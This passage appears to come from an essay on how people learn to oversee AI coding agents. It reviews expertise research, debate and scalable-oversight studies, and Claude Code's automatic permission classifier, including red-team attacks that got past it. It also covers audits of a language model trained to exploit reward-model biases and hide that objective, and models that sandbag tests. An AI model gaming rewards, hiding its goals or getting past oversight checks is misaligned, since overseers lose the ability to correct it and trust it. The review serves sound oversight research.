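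Sometimes feedback misleads. Robin Hogarth, who also studied judgement, distinguished kind learning environments from wicked ones. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a blog post on his work, explains that feedback is accurate and reliable in a kind environment but missing or biased in a wicked one. The example that Kahneman and Klein found most compelling was an early 20th-century doctor who often had a feeling that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by touching the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and his intuitions seemed accurate.

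A reviewer could fall into a milder version of this trap. Suppose the developer distrusts a sound refund change and sends it back, and the agent breaks something while reworking it. The change now fails, which seems to confirm the developer's suspicion.

### Judges of grain, cattle and accounts

James Shanteau compared professions in 1992 to see where experts perform well. As Kahneman and Klein report, he found expertise in livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and several others. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The successful groups tended to have predictable outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback. It also helped if what they judged did not change during the assessment.

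In several of the successful professions, people judge things they did not produce. A grain inspector didn't grow the grain, and a photo interpreter may never have flown the plane that took the picture. This supports the prediction view, but the comparison does not record these people's earlier experience, and some livestock judges may well have raised cattle.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they did well at some of their tasks and badly at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Auditors are especially relevant because they check accounts that other people prepared. Those who are good with hard figures, such as the money that customers owe a company, may be much worse at reading signs of fraud. Similarly, a developer who reliably predicts when an agent's change will break the build may be unable to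 predict when it will pay a customer twice. Success at the first kind of prediction could even make the developer overconfident about the second.

Experts can't use their confidence to tell when a judgment is outside their skill. Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he could tell how each of them would turn out. The training school later sent back statistics showing that the assessments were practically worthless. This is a problem for the idea that people predict, check and correct, because he was just as sure about the next candidate after getting this feedback.

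When cues are weak, simple formulas also predict better than people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Much of the advantage comes from consistency, since a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time. In one experiment, 29 clinicians classified psychiatric patients from their personality tests, and a researcher built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

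If an agent's failures leave only faint signs, a simple tally of the jobs the agent tends to get wrong might serve an overseer better than intuition built through practice. But a tally goes out of date when conditions change, including when a new version of the agent is released. Finding out whether agents give overseers valid cues and prompt feedback at all requires evidence from people who work with them.

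### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasting is the most favourable case for the prediction view, and the blog post on Hogarth gives it as his example of a kind environment. Forecasters start from numerical models, which are programs that calculate how the atmosphere will change from its present state. Most forecasters did not write these programs, but they see a model's output every day and the actual weather soon afterwards, so they can learn the model's typical errors. A forecaster might notice that one model tends to predict rain too early in a certain valley, or temperatures that are too high on clear winter nights, and adjust the forecast. Forecasts also do not affect the weather, whereas the typhoid doctor affected what happened to his patients.

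US forecasters have given the public a percentage chance of rain since the 1960s, so researchers could compare their forecasts with what happened. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler did this in the 1970s and found that the forecasters were very well calibrated. When they gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time. People in many other jobs are much more confident than they should be.

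Weather forecasters' skill is fractionated too. Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. But forecasters seem to know their limits, and readily say that a colleague in another area understands the weather there better.

This is good evidence that people can learn a system's weaknesses without experience building such systems, but much weaker evidence that they can do so without experience of the task. A forecaster has usually studied meteorology and made many forecasts, which is the same task the model does. Some meteorologists have long worried that forecasters who rely on the models will lose their own forecasting ability. The forecaster therefore resembles the shop's developer, who knows payments but did not train the agent. The shop's finance manager, who has never written code, is more like someone who learned to correct a weather model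 only by comparing its output with the weather outside. That might work for rain, but forecasters' good record is not evidence that it would.

### Scoring predictions

An overseer who wants to learn from predictions has to keep score, because people easily forget the guesses that went wrong. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist, proposed a simple way to do it in 1950. The forecaster states a probability f for each event. Afterwards the outcome o counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average squared difference over N forecasts:

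Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Saying 0.5 every time earns 0.25.

Suppose the developer predicts whether each of four changes from the agent will pass inspection:

| Forecast that the change will pass | Outcome | Squared error | Squared error of always saying 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | pass | 0.01 | 0.0625 |
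| 0.7 | pass | 0.09 | 0.0625 |
| 0.8 | fail | 0.64 | 0.5625 |
| 0.6 | pass | 0.16 | 0.0625 |
| **Average** | | **0.225** | **0.1875** |

The developer's score is 0.225. Three of the four changes passed, so someone who forecast 0.75 every time without looking at the changes would have scored 0.1875, which is better. The developer's forecasts also average 0.75, so their overall confidence was right, but the forecasts varied in an unhelpful way, since the change that failed got a higher forecast than two of the changes that passed. Predictive understanding means beating the base rate, so the developer didn't show it on these four changes.

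Nobody could have known in advance that the pass rate would be 0.75, so a fairer comparison would use the rate from earlier jobs. If that rate had been 0.9, forecasting 0.9 each time would have scored 0.21, still slightly better than the developer. But four forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by. If the developer had said 0.6 for the change that failed, they would have scored 0.155 and looked skilled.

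Brier's score has the useful property that nobody can expect to improve it by exaggerating. If the developer really believes that a change has probability p of passing but states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q = p. With a true belief of 0.8, saying 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, while claiming certainty gives 0.20. A developer who wants a good score should therefore say what they believe.

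A prediction score is only as reliable as the outcomes used to calculate it. If "pass" means that the automated tests passed, the refund change that pays customers twice counts as a pass, and a developer who confidently predicted a pass gets a good score. The developer would be learning to predict test results. To learn to predict double refunds, they would need somebody to find out which changes cause them. Courses can provide this information by using cases with known faults, but it is often missing in everyday work.

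### Talking like a physicist

Another way to gain expertise without doing the work may be to spend a long time talking to the people who do it. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this interactional expertise and describe it as fluency in the language of a field, gained by living among its practitioners and being corrected by them. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. In their view, managers of large scientific projects and reviewers of papers outside their own specialism often rely on interactional expertise.

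Conversation also gives feedback, though it is less like scored prediction than weather forecasting is. A newcomer says something slightly wrong, sees an expert wince, and learns. After two years of lunches with payments developers, the shop's finance manager might know to ask what happens when the card processor doesn't respond, even without ever having written code.

Collins and his colleagues tested the idea with an imitation game adapted from Alan Turing's. A judge with a certain kind of expertise sends written questions to two hidden people. One shares the expertise and the other pretends to. The judge then has to say which is which.

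Colour-blind people played the game by pretending to see colours normally, and the judges could not reliably identify them. Collins and his colleagues had expected this, because colour-blind people spend their lives among people who talk about colour. People without perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it alone, pretended to have it, and the judges usually identified them. Most people have spent little time among those who discuss what perfect pitch is like.

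Collins then took the test himself. Since the 1970s he had studied physicists who search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, but he had never worked as a physicist. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same seven questions, which required explanation but no calculation. Nine physicists from the field read both sets of answers. Seven could not tell who was who, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

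That result is impressive, and it counts against the idea that outsiders can never understand a field from the inside. But it took one unusually dedicated person some thirty years of talking to physicists, so this route is hardly quick. It also needs a community of people who do the work and are willing to talk about it, which may become harder to find if agents take over the work.

The larger problem is that talking like an expert is a different skill from detecting faults. Nobody gave Collins a flawed detector design and asked him to find the flaw. A person might discuss timeouts and repeated payments well enough to fool payments developers, and still miss the line that pays a customer twice. In signal detection terms, the game measured the judges' sensitivity to the difference between Collins and a physicist, not Collins's own sensitivity to bad physics.

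## The view that oversight should not rest on one person's judgement

The first two views disagree about how people learn to catch an agent's faults, but both expect a well-prepared person to catch them. Defenders of the third view think this is too much to expect of anyone. A coding agent can take hundreds of actions in a session, nearly all of them harmless. A person who has to approve each one will either slow the agent down until it is hardly worth using, or stop paying attention. Defenders of this view would rather have tests, automatic checks, other AI systems and institutions do most of the oversight.

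### Rules that assume a capable overseer

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts on how people should oversee the algorithms that governments use. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. They all assume that a person can tell when the algorithm is wrong. According to Green, most research suggests that people can't do this reliably.

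Police in London who used live facial recognition thought the computer's matches were right about three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States erred in the other direction, often overriding an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial, which increased the number of people detained. Telling overseers to be more suspicious of the algorithm might have helped the police but would not have helped the judges.

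Green's review finds that the usual remedies work poorly. Explanations of an algorithm's output did not improve people's use of it, and sometimes made them trust wrong advice more. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Drawing partly on Bainbridge, Green also describes a more basic problem, which is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to correct it. He thinks judging the quality of an algorithm's prediction is harder than making a prediction oneself.

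Green's other objection is that nominal human oversight makes it easier for the people who sell and choose a system to avoid blame. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who nominally oversaw it, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but he holds the people who sold and chose the system more responsible.

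He proposes that an agency should have to justify in writing any plan to use an algorithm for an important decision. If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency would need experiments showing that people can provide it, ideally first with lay people and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan.

Most of the algorithms in Green's review give a score or a match for a person, and officials often can't test whether it is right, whereas a developer can at least run an agent's code. Green also calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question, and cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His evidence shows that oversight often fails as governments now arrange it, but not that people would fail regardless of how they were trained.

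### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its users for permission before many of its actions. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would instead start in "auto mode", in which an automatic classifier checks each action and blocks any that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

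Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. An approval rate is a poor measure of skill, as the random and careful reviewers showed, and Anthropic thinks most of the prompts were for safe commands. Its better evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

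They refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's counts show how far the two overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
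| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers had also checked whatever auto mode allowed, they would have caught 6 more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to keep a person as a backup. A person who saw only a few prompts might do better, though, since the testers did best early on.

These figures are hit rates. Comparing sensitivity also requires false-alarm rates, which Anthropic does not give. If the testers refused 3% of safe commands, which is how often ordinary users refuse prompts of any kind, their sensitivity (d') would be about 0.8 and their response bias (c) about 1.5. That would make them poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and very reluctant to object. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two groups of people. There is no similar estimate for auto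 mode. One customer reports that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions, but not how often those blocks were correct.

The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and Anthropic does not mention any training in spotting dangerous commands. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when prompts keep coming, but gives little evidence of how well a trained person could do.

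Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model did the grading.

Anthropic says that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, a claim that seems to rest on these two comparisons. Two outside firms also attacked the system, one with harmful actions and the other with hidden instructions in material the agent reads, but the published results don't include human reviewers for comparison. Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned every test, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is unlikely to disappear under better conditions.

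Auto mode would probably miss the fault in the refund job. The classifier checks for dangerous actions, but the agent edits eleven files in the shop's own code, which is neither destructive nor aimed outside the shop's environment. A change that will pay customers twice therefore looks like ordinary work. Users also seem to think harder about some decisions than others, since they rejected 39% of Claude's plans.

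### Helping a non-expert judge

An AI system might help a person judge work that no automatic test can assess. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the wider problem of supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. This problem is hard to study because nobody could grade the answers of a system that knew more than any person.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe a way round this, based on a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts check their results only at the end. A method that passes this test might also work where there are no experts to ask.

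Bowman and colleagues' own trial was simpler and used questions with known answers. With a chat assistant, people's accuracy on specialist exam questions rose from 57% to 75%, while the assistant alone scored at most 66%. On questions about a story that people had five minutes to read, their accuracy rose from 49% to 77%. The human figures for each task come from only four people, because the researchers excluded one participant per task who did better unaided than the assistant did.

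The participants saw the right answer after every question, which is the prompt feedback required under the prediction view. Their notes suggest that they learned some things about the assistant, such as to trust its facts and distrust its arithmetic. But their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. One hundred varied questions is not much practice, so this is weak evidence that practice doesn't help.

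Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a more ambitious form of help, called debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. In the refund job, one system might defend the change while the other points out that it pays twice if the card processor doesn't respond. The finance manager would not have thought of this, but could ask someone to test it. The method assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

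*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with questions about short stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. It compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used a similar task with AI debaters, and the table takes its results for human judges from a review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). The newest results are in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In all of these experiments, the judge chose between two answers.

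| Experiment | Debaters | Compared with | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | A single adviser | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | A single adviser | 80% | 78% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | AI models | No help | 60% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same judges before the debate | 41% | 58% |

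Carro and colleagues' debaters argued about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, with no hidden text to quote from. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, which helps to explain why accuracy began below the 50% that guessing would achieve. Debate improved the judges' accuracy and a single adviser did not, but the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19.

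An agent that explains its own work is a single adviser, so the results for single advisers matter here. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Those advisers had instructions to defend a wrong answer half the time. Ordinary agents have no such instructions, so the danger in daily work may be smaller.

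Debate still depends on the judge's skill. The two best judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment got all 36 of their debates between humans right, while others did much worse. In 38% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round. Michael and colleagues recommend training judges. Nobody seems to have shown yet that practice makes people better at judging debates, and Carro and colleagues could not test it because each person judged only one debate.

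Their experiment gives more support to spreading the judgement over several people. When the researchers combined the judges' separate answers, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting judges discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model would save more time, but the results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. AI assistance may also become less effective as agents improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods across four games. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

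### Managers and auditors

Managers already oversee specialists whose work they cannot check in detail. A hospital director may know nothing about surgery but can compare a surgeon's results with those of colleagues and ask another surgeon about a doubtful case. The director also knows that a careless surgeon may be sued or lose their licence. Auditors check a sample of a company's transactions, ask its banks to confirm balances, and test whether one employee could move money without a second signature. Auditors can also be liable for careless work.

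An agent's track record is a weaker guide to its future performance than a person's. A surgeon who has done well for ten years will probably do well next month, but a company can replace an agent's model overnight. Agents can also do well in one place and badly in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. After an early failure, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal and gave away a games console.

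A second opinion is useful only if the second reviewer makes different mistakes, and two copies of one model may well make the same ones. Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges after giving some of them false beliefs. When three copies of the same model had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58% to 64% when they discussed the case. The researchers also gave those judges different personas, so the improvement may not be due only to the mix of models.

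Liability affects how surgeons act because they have something to lose. An AI agent has nothing to lose, so a person or a company has to be liable instead, and it may be unclear which when one company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act handles this badly, because it assumes that roles are clearly separate and that a system's risks stay fairly stable. They add that regulators check only intermittently and lack the tools to monitor agents and intervene.

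Managers and auditors often know something about the work they oversee. Auditors train in accounting, and many managers once did the work they now supervise. Their success therefore doesn't show that an institution can do without people who know the work.

### Someone still has to judge the checks

Defenders of the other two views can reply that checks are useful, but that the overseer still needs judgement to tell where they fail. In the refund job, the tests passed because the simulated card processor always answered. Defenders of task experience would say that only someone who has worked on payments is likely to notice this gap. Defenders of prediction would say that people have to learn where a check fails by predicting its results, just as they do with an agent.

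Claude Code's users show how relying on one person's judgement can go wrong. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything, so a single poor decision replaced many smaller ones. Claude Code's auto mode now ignores the broadest rules.

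The classifier also needed skilled people to find its weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, devised attacks that got past it and recommended improvements. Anthropic made changes, and the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so the refund change goes back to the shop's developer.

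Supporters of the third view have a good answer to part of this. The people who design a check can take their time, work together and try it on thousands of cases with known answers, whereas a developer facing a permission prompt may give it a few seconds. One good check can then protect every user, so far fewer people need the expertise to build it. This works well for dangerous commands, which are much the same everywhere, but less well for the refund change, because no central team knows what this shop's refunds should do. Someone at the shop has to decide what to test, and if the paradox of supervision is real, delegating the work to agents may leave fewer people able to do that.

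## Does knowing how a system works help people predict it?

A person can know a great deal about how a system works and still be poor at predicting what it will do. An engineer who helped train the agent's model knows things about it that the shop's developer never will, but may be no better at predicting which refund changes are likely to go wrong. Experiments that compare an agent's builders with other overseers are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from studies of simpler machines and from researchers who studied AI models they had not trained.

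### Learning to fire a phaser

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested whether people operate a machine better if they know what happens inside it. They built a control panel with a power switch, a three-way selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights. Forty people learned ten procedures for it. Two made a light flash when everything worked. The other eight dealt with hidden faults, some of which the user could report but not fix.

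Half of the participants, the informed group, first learned how the panel worked. They read that it controlled the phasers, or ray guns, of the starship Enterprise from *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship to an energy booster, then to two accumulators that stored it, and then from the selected accumulator to the phasers. The informed group also studied a diagram and had to answer every question in a quiz correctly, which took 19 minutes on average. The rote group skipped this instruction. Both groups then had identical step-by-step training in the ten procedures.

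| | Informed group | Rote group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Average errors while learning a procedure | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Correct right after training | 82% | 70% |
| Correct a week later | 78% | 71% |
| Available shortcuts taken a week later | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

The informed group did better on every measure, but it learned only three of the ten procedures significantly faster. Two of those three were the first in which an accumulator failed and the user had to switch to the other. The switch is obvious to someone who knows that there are two stores of energy, but the rote group took two to three times as long to learn these procedures. Over all ten procedures, the informed group saved about 760 seconds, less than the 1,141 seconds it had spent learning how the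 panel worked.

The result on shortcuts is probably the most relevant to an overseer. Kieras and Bovair had put unnecessary steps into four of the procedures. If the booster was dead, for instance, its light stayed off when the power came on, so selecting an accumulator and pressing the button was pointless. When the researchers asked everyone to look for shortcuts, the rote group's accuracy fell from 70% to 60%, while the informed group's hardly changed. People who don't know what a step is for can't tell whether it is safe to leave out. A developer reading an agent's plan has a similar problem when a step is missing.

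Most people in both groups handled one fault incorrectly. The main accumulator's light was on, so it was working, but the phasers would not fire. The fault therefore had to be in the phasers, and trying the other accumulator was pointless. About 80% of the informed group tried it anyway, as did 90% of the rote group. The informed group knew enough to work out the answer, but both groups seem to have learned from the other faults to always try the other accumulator next. A week later, only two people in the informed group handled this fault correctly, compared with four in the rote group.

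In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five who knew how the panel worked took an average of 7.4 actions to make the light flash for the first time, and the method they chose takes at least 7. Four of the five who didn't know how it worked took an average of 26 actions to find a method that takes 5. People in this second group said that the device seemed random or that the experimenters were tricking them, and one wanted to throw the machine out of the window.

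However, the group without the diagram caught up by its third run through the faults, when it needed about 8 actions per fault, as the informed group had on its second run. Trial and error with immediate feedback had taught them roughly what the diagram would have, which fits the prediction view, although three of the five ran out of time before the experimenter thought they had mastered the device. It also helped that their mistakes did no harm, whereas a shop would lose money if its developer had to learn about double refunds by issuing hundreds of them.

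### Connections and physics

The informed group had learned several things at once, including an exciting story, some physics and how the parts connect. Kieras (1984) separated these in an experiment with 30 people, reported in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*. One group studied only the story and its invented physics. They read about dilithium crystals that control the meeting of matter and antimatter, and about a doughnut-shaped vessel that stores the energy in "energon rings". They also had a diagram and a quiz, but were not told what each control did. Another group learned only which control acted on which part, without the story and with part names that didn't reveal their function, such as "pulser". Everyone then tried to work out how to operate the panel in ten situations.

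| What the group learned first | People | Average actions per situation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the panel worked | 5 | 24.3 |
| The story and its physics | 5 | 17.7 |
| The connections | 10 | 6.3 |
| The connections and the story | 10 | 6.3 |

Knowing the connections cut the number of actions by more than two thirds. The physics may have helped a little, but the difference was not statistically significant, and groups of five are too small to rule out a modest benefit. Kieras also wrote a computer program that could work out the procedures without any physics, using only the connections and the rule that power flows along them.

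Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a system works helps only if users have to infer what to do and the knowledge lets them infer it. Most people make phone calls without knowing how a telephone exchange works. Useful knowledge can also be superficial, as it was in their study. They add that experts usually know both how a system works and how to operate it, so people can easily assume that operating it depends on knowing how it works. Similarly, if AI engineers turn out to be good at overseeing agents, the reason may be that they use agents all day.

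Research on industrial processes also suggests that theory alone does little to help people run a system or find its faults. *The Effects of Type of Knowledge upon Human Problem Solving in a Process Control Task*, published by Nancy Morris and William Rouse in 1985, describes an experiment with a simulated process plant. Some participants learned the principles that governed the plant, some learned guidelines for running it, and others learned both or neither. A written test showed that the groups had learned different things. But the principles had no apparent effect on how well participants ran the plant or diagnosed unfamiliar faults, while the guidelines made their control steadier. Morris and Rouse also reviewed research on troubleshooting that year, and likewise found that teaching theory is not an effective way to make people good at finding faults unless they also learn how to apply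 it.

For the refund job, the connections would be facts about what the agent can see and change, such as which files it can edit, what information it drops when a session runs long, and what the tests run against. If the developer knows that the tests use a simulated card processor that always answers, they can infer that a passing test doesn't show how the code handles timeouts. The mathematics of how the model learned is more like the energon rings because, although it is true, the developer can't use it to work out whether the retry code needs checking.

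But the comparison is limited, because the panel had a handful of hidden parts and did the same thing every time. Engineers can draw such a diagram for the software around a model but not for the model itself, and a language model may respond differently to the same request if given it twice.

### Pilots who used the system every day

People might pick up these connections through long use. Airline pilots are a good test because they work with complex automation for years without having built it. Their flight-management system flies the aircraft along a route they enter. It has many modes, each with its own way of controlling speed and height, and it sometimes changes mode without a pilot's command.

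Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, put 20 pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen already flew the aircraft on regular services and averaged about 1,000 hours of experience with this kind of cockpit. The other six had none and were just finishing their training for it. Few of the 20 had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route.

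The pilots did much worse in unusual situations. Sarter and Woods asked them how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. At that speed the automatic throttle is still driving the engines towards take-off power, so if the pilot only pulls the throttles back, they may move forward again. The pilot has to disconnect the automatic throttle first. Of the 20 pilots, 16 left this step out, and one of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure.

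The pilots were also poor at predicting the system. Only five could name both of the most important messages it would display during take-off. Later in the flight, the researchers cut the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although the indicator had disappeared from the display they were looking at.

Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering new instructions for it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Five of the trainees also had difficulty programming a descent to avoid other traffic, while none of the experienced pilots did. But the two groups showed major differences on only three of the tasks, and neither reliably understood the abandoned take-off.

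Sarter and Woods give several reasons why years of flying had left these gaps. Unusual situations rarely come up, and the cockpit displays give little feedback on what the automation is doing. Pilots can also avoid the parts they don't understand by relying on a few familiar methods. This is close to what Kahneman and Klein would expect, since people can't learn from cues they seldom see or corrections they never get. The pilots were not always aware of the gaps, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

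About 15% of the pilots knew what the automatic throttle does during take-off but didn't use that knowledge when they had to describe how to stop. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge. It may also explain why the participants who learned the principles of the simulated plant ran it no better than the others.

Sarter and Woods designed the flight to expose gaps they already suspected, so their figures do not show how often pilots get into difficulty on ordinary flights. For some answers, pilots also only described what they would do. A pilot who actually felt the throttles move might well hold them back, as two participants said they would.

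A larger study found a similar lack of understanding. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which the automation had done something unexpected. Between 19% and 86% gave a complete and correct explanation, depending on the event, and understanding fell as the automation became more complex. Neither flying experience nor experience with automation was related to how well they did, though pilots with little experience of any kind might have done worse.

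Both results are a warning for a developer who has supervised an agent through hundreds of small changes. The developer may predict small changes well and still have no idea what the agent does when an outside service fails halfway through a job. Such a failure may come up once a year, and if the change passes its tests, nobody will tell the developer that anything was wrong.

According to Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, pilots can do better without becoming engineers, but they need to know how the system gets its information, what it controls and what its targets are. This is close to the knowledge of connections that helped Kieras's participants. Decision Research adds that this knowledge gives pilots only a framework and is not sufficient by itself.

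### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

People can also predict a system well without noticing when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. Some people saw how the model worked, and others saw only its predictions. The simpler of the two versions used this formula:

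predicted price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

The other version used eight facts about each apartment, including its distance from the subway. Both versions gave the same predictions for almost all the apartments in the test, so any difference between the groups came from what each group could see of the model.

In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They were no more likely than the others to follow its predictions for ordinary apartments, although following them exactly would have made everyone more accurate. People who saw the long formula were among the worst at guessing the model's output, so seeing more of how the model worked did not always help people predict it.

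The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which makes little sense in a home with one bedroom. People who couldn't see the formula understood the model less well. They had guessed that it would predict a lower price, apparently because they assumed that it took the odd layout into account. But they judged the apartment better than people who could see the formula, whose own estimates stayed closer to the model's inflated price.

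A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer did harm. In the fourth, the harm returned, but it essentially disappeared among people who were warned that the layout was unusual. The researchers think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself.

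The researchers found the misleading apartments by noticing how much the formula added for each bathroom. They say that this would have been harder with a model they could not see into. Seeing the formula did not help participants catch the model's mistake, but they were pricing one apartment after another, while the researchers were looking for cases in which the model would fail.

The participants were not experts in housing or statistics, and a two-term formula is much simpler than a coding agent. Still, the result suggests that giving an overseer a description of the system is not enough. The shop's developer may know that the simulated card processor always responds and still approve the refund change, because the developer was reading code and didn't consider what the tests could miss.

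### Searching for a hidden objective

Nobody can read a language model the way they can read a price formula. A model has billions of weights, which are numbers set during training, and their individual values mean nothing to a human reader. Researchers who want to know what a model will do have to ask it questions, use tools to examine its internals, or study the material that shaped it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can uncover the hidden objective of a model they did not train. One team of researchers trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, which automatically score a model's answers during training. For example, the language model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because it had learned that reward models score such recipes highly. The team also trained the model not to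 reveal this objective. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

*AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. None of the teams had trained the model, so people can discover something important about a model they did not build, but they seem to need information about how it was built.

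The comparison is weaker than it looks because only one team failed, and it could only send the model questions. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The investigators were also AI researchers who probably had plenty of experience building other models, so payments developers with the same access might have found nothing.

*AuditBench* cites another 2025 experiment, by Taylor and colleagues, in which investigators who could only question the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests. *AuditBench* extends the method to a more varied set of hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare investigation tools across behaviours and ways of training. Its models are designed to resist direct questioning, because a model that readily revealed its hidden behaviour would be too easy to catch.

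Most overseers have only the kind of access these investigators had when they failed. The shop's developer can question the agent and watch what it does but can't look at the training data. The developer's job is easier, though, because the four teams were looking for something the model had learned to hide. The developer mostly needs to know what mistakes the agent tends to make in payment code, and the agent isn't hiding those.

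### What building a model leaves out

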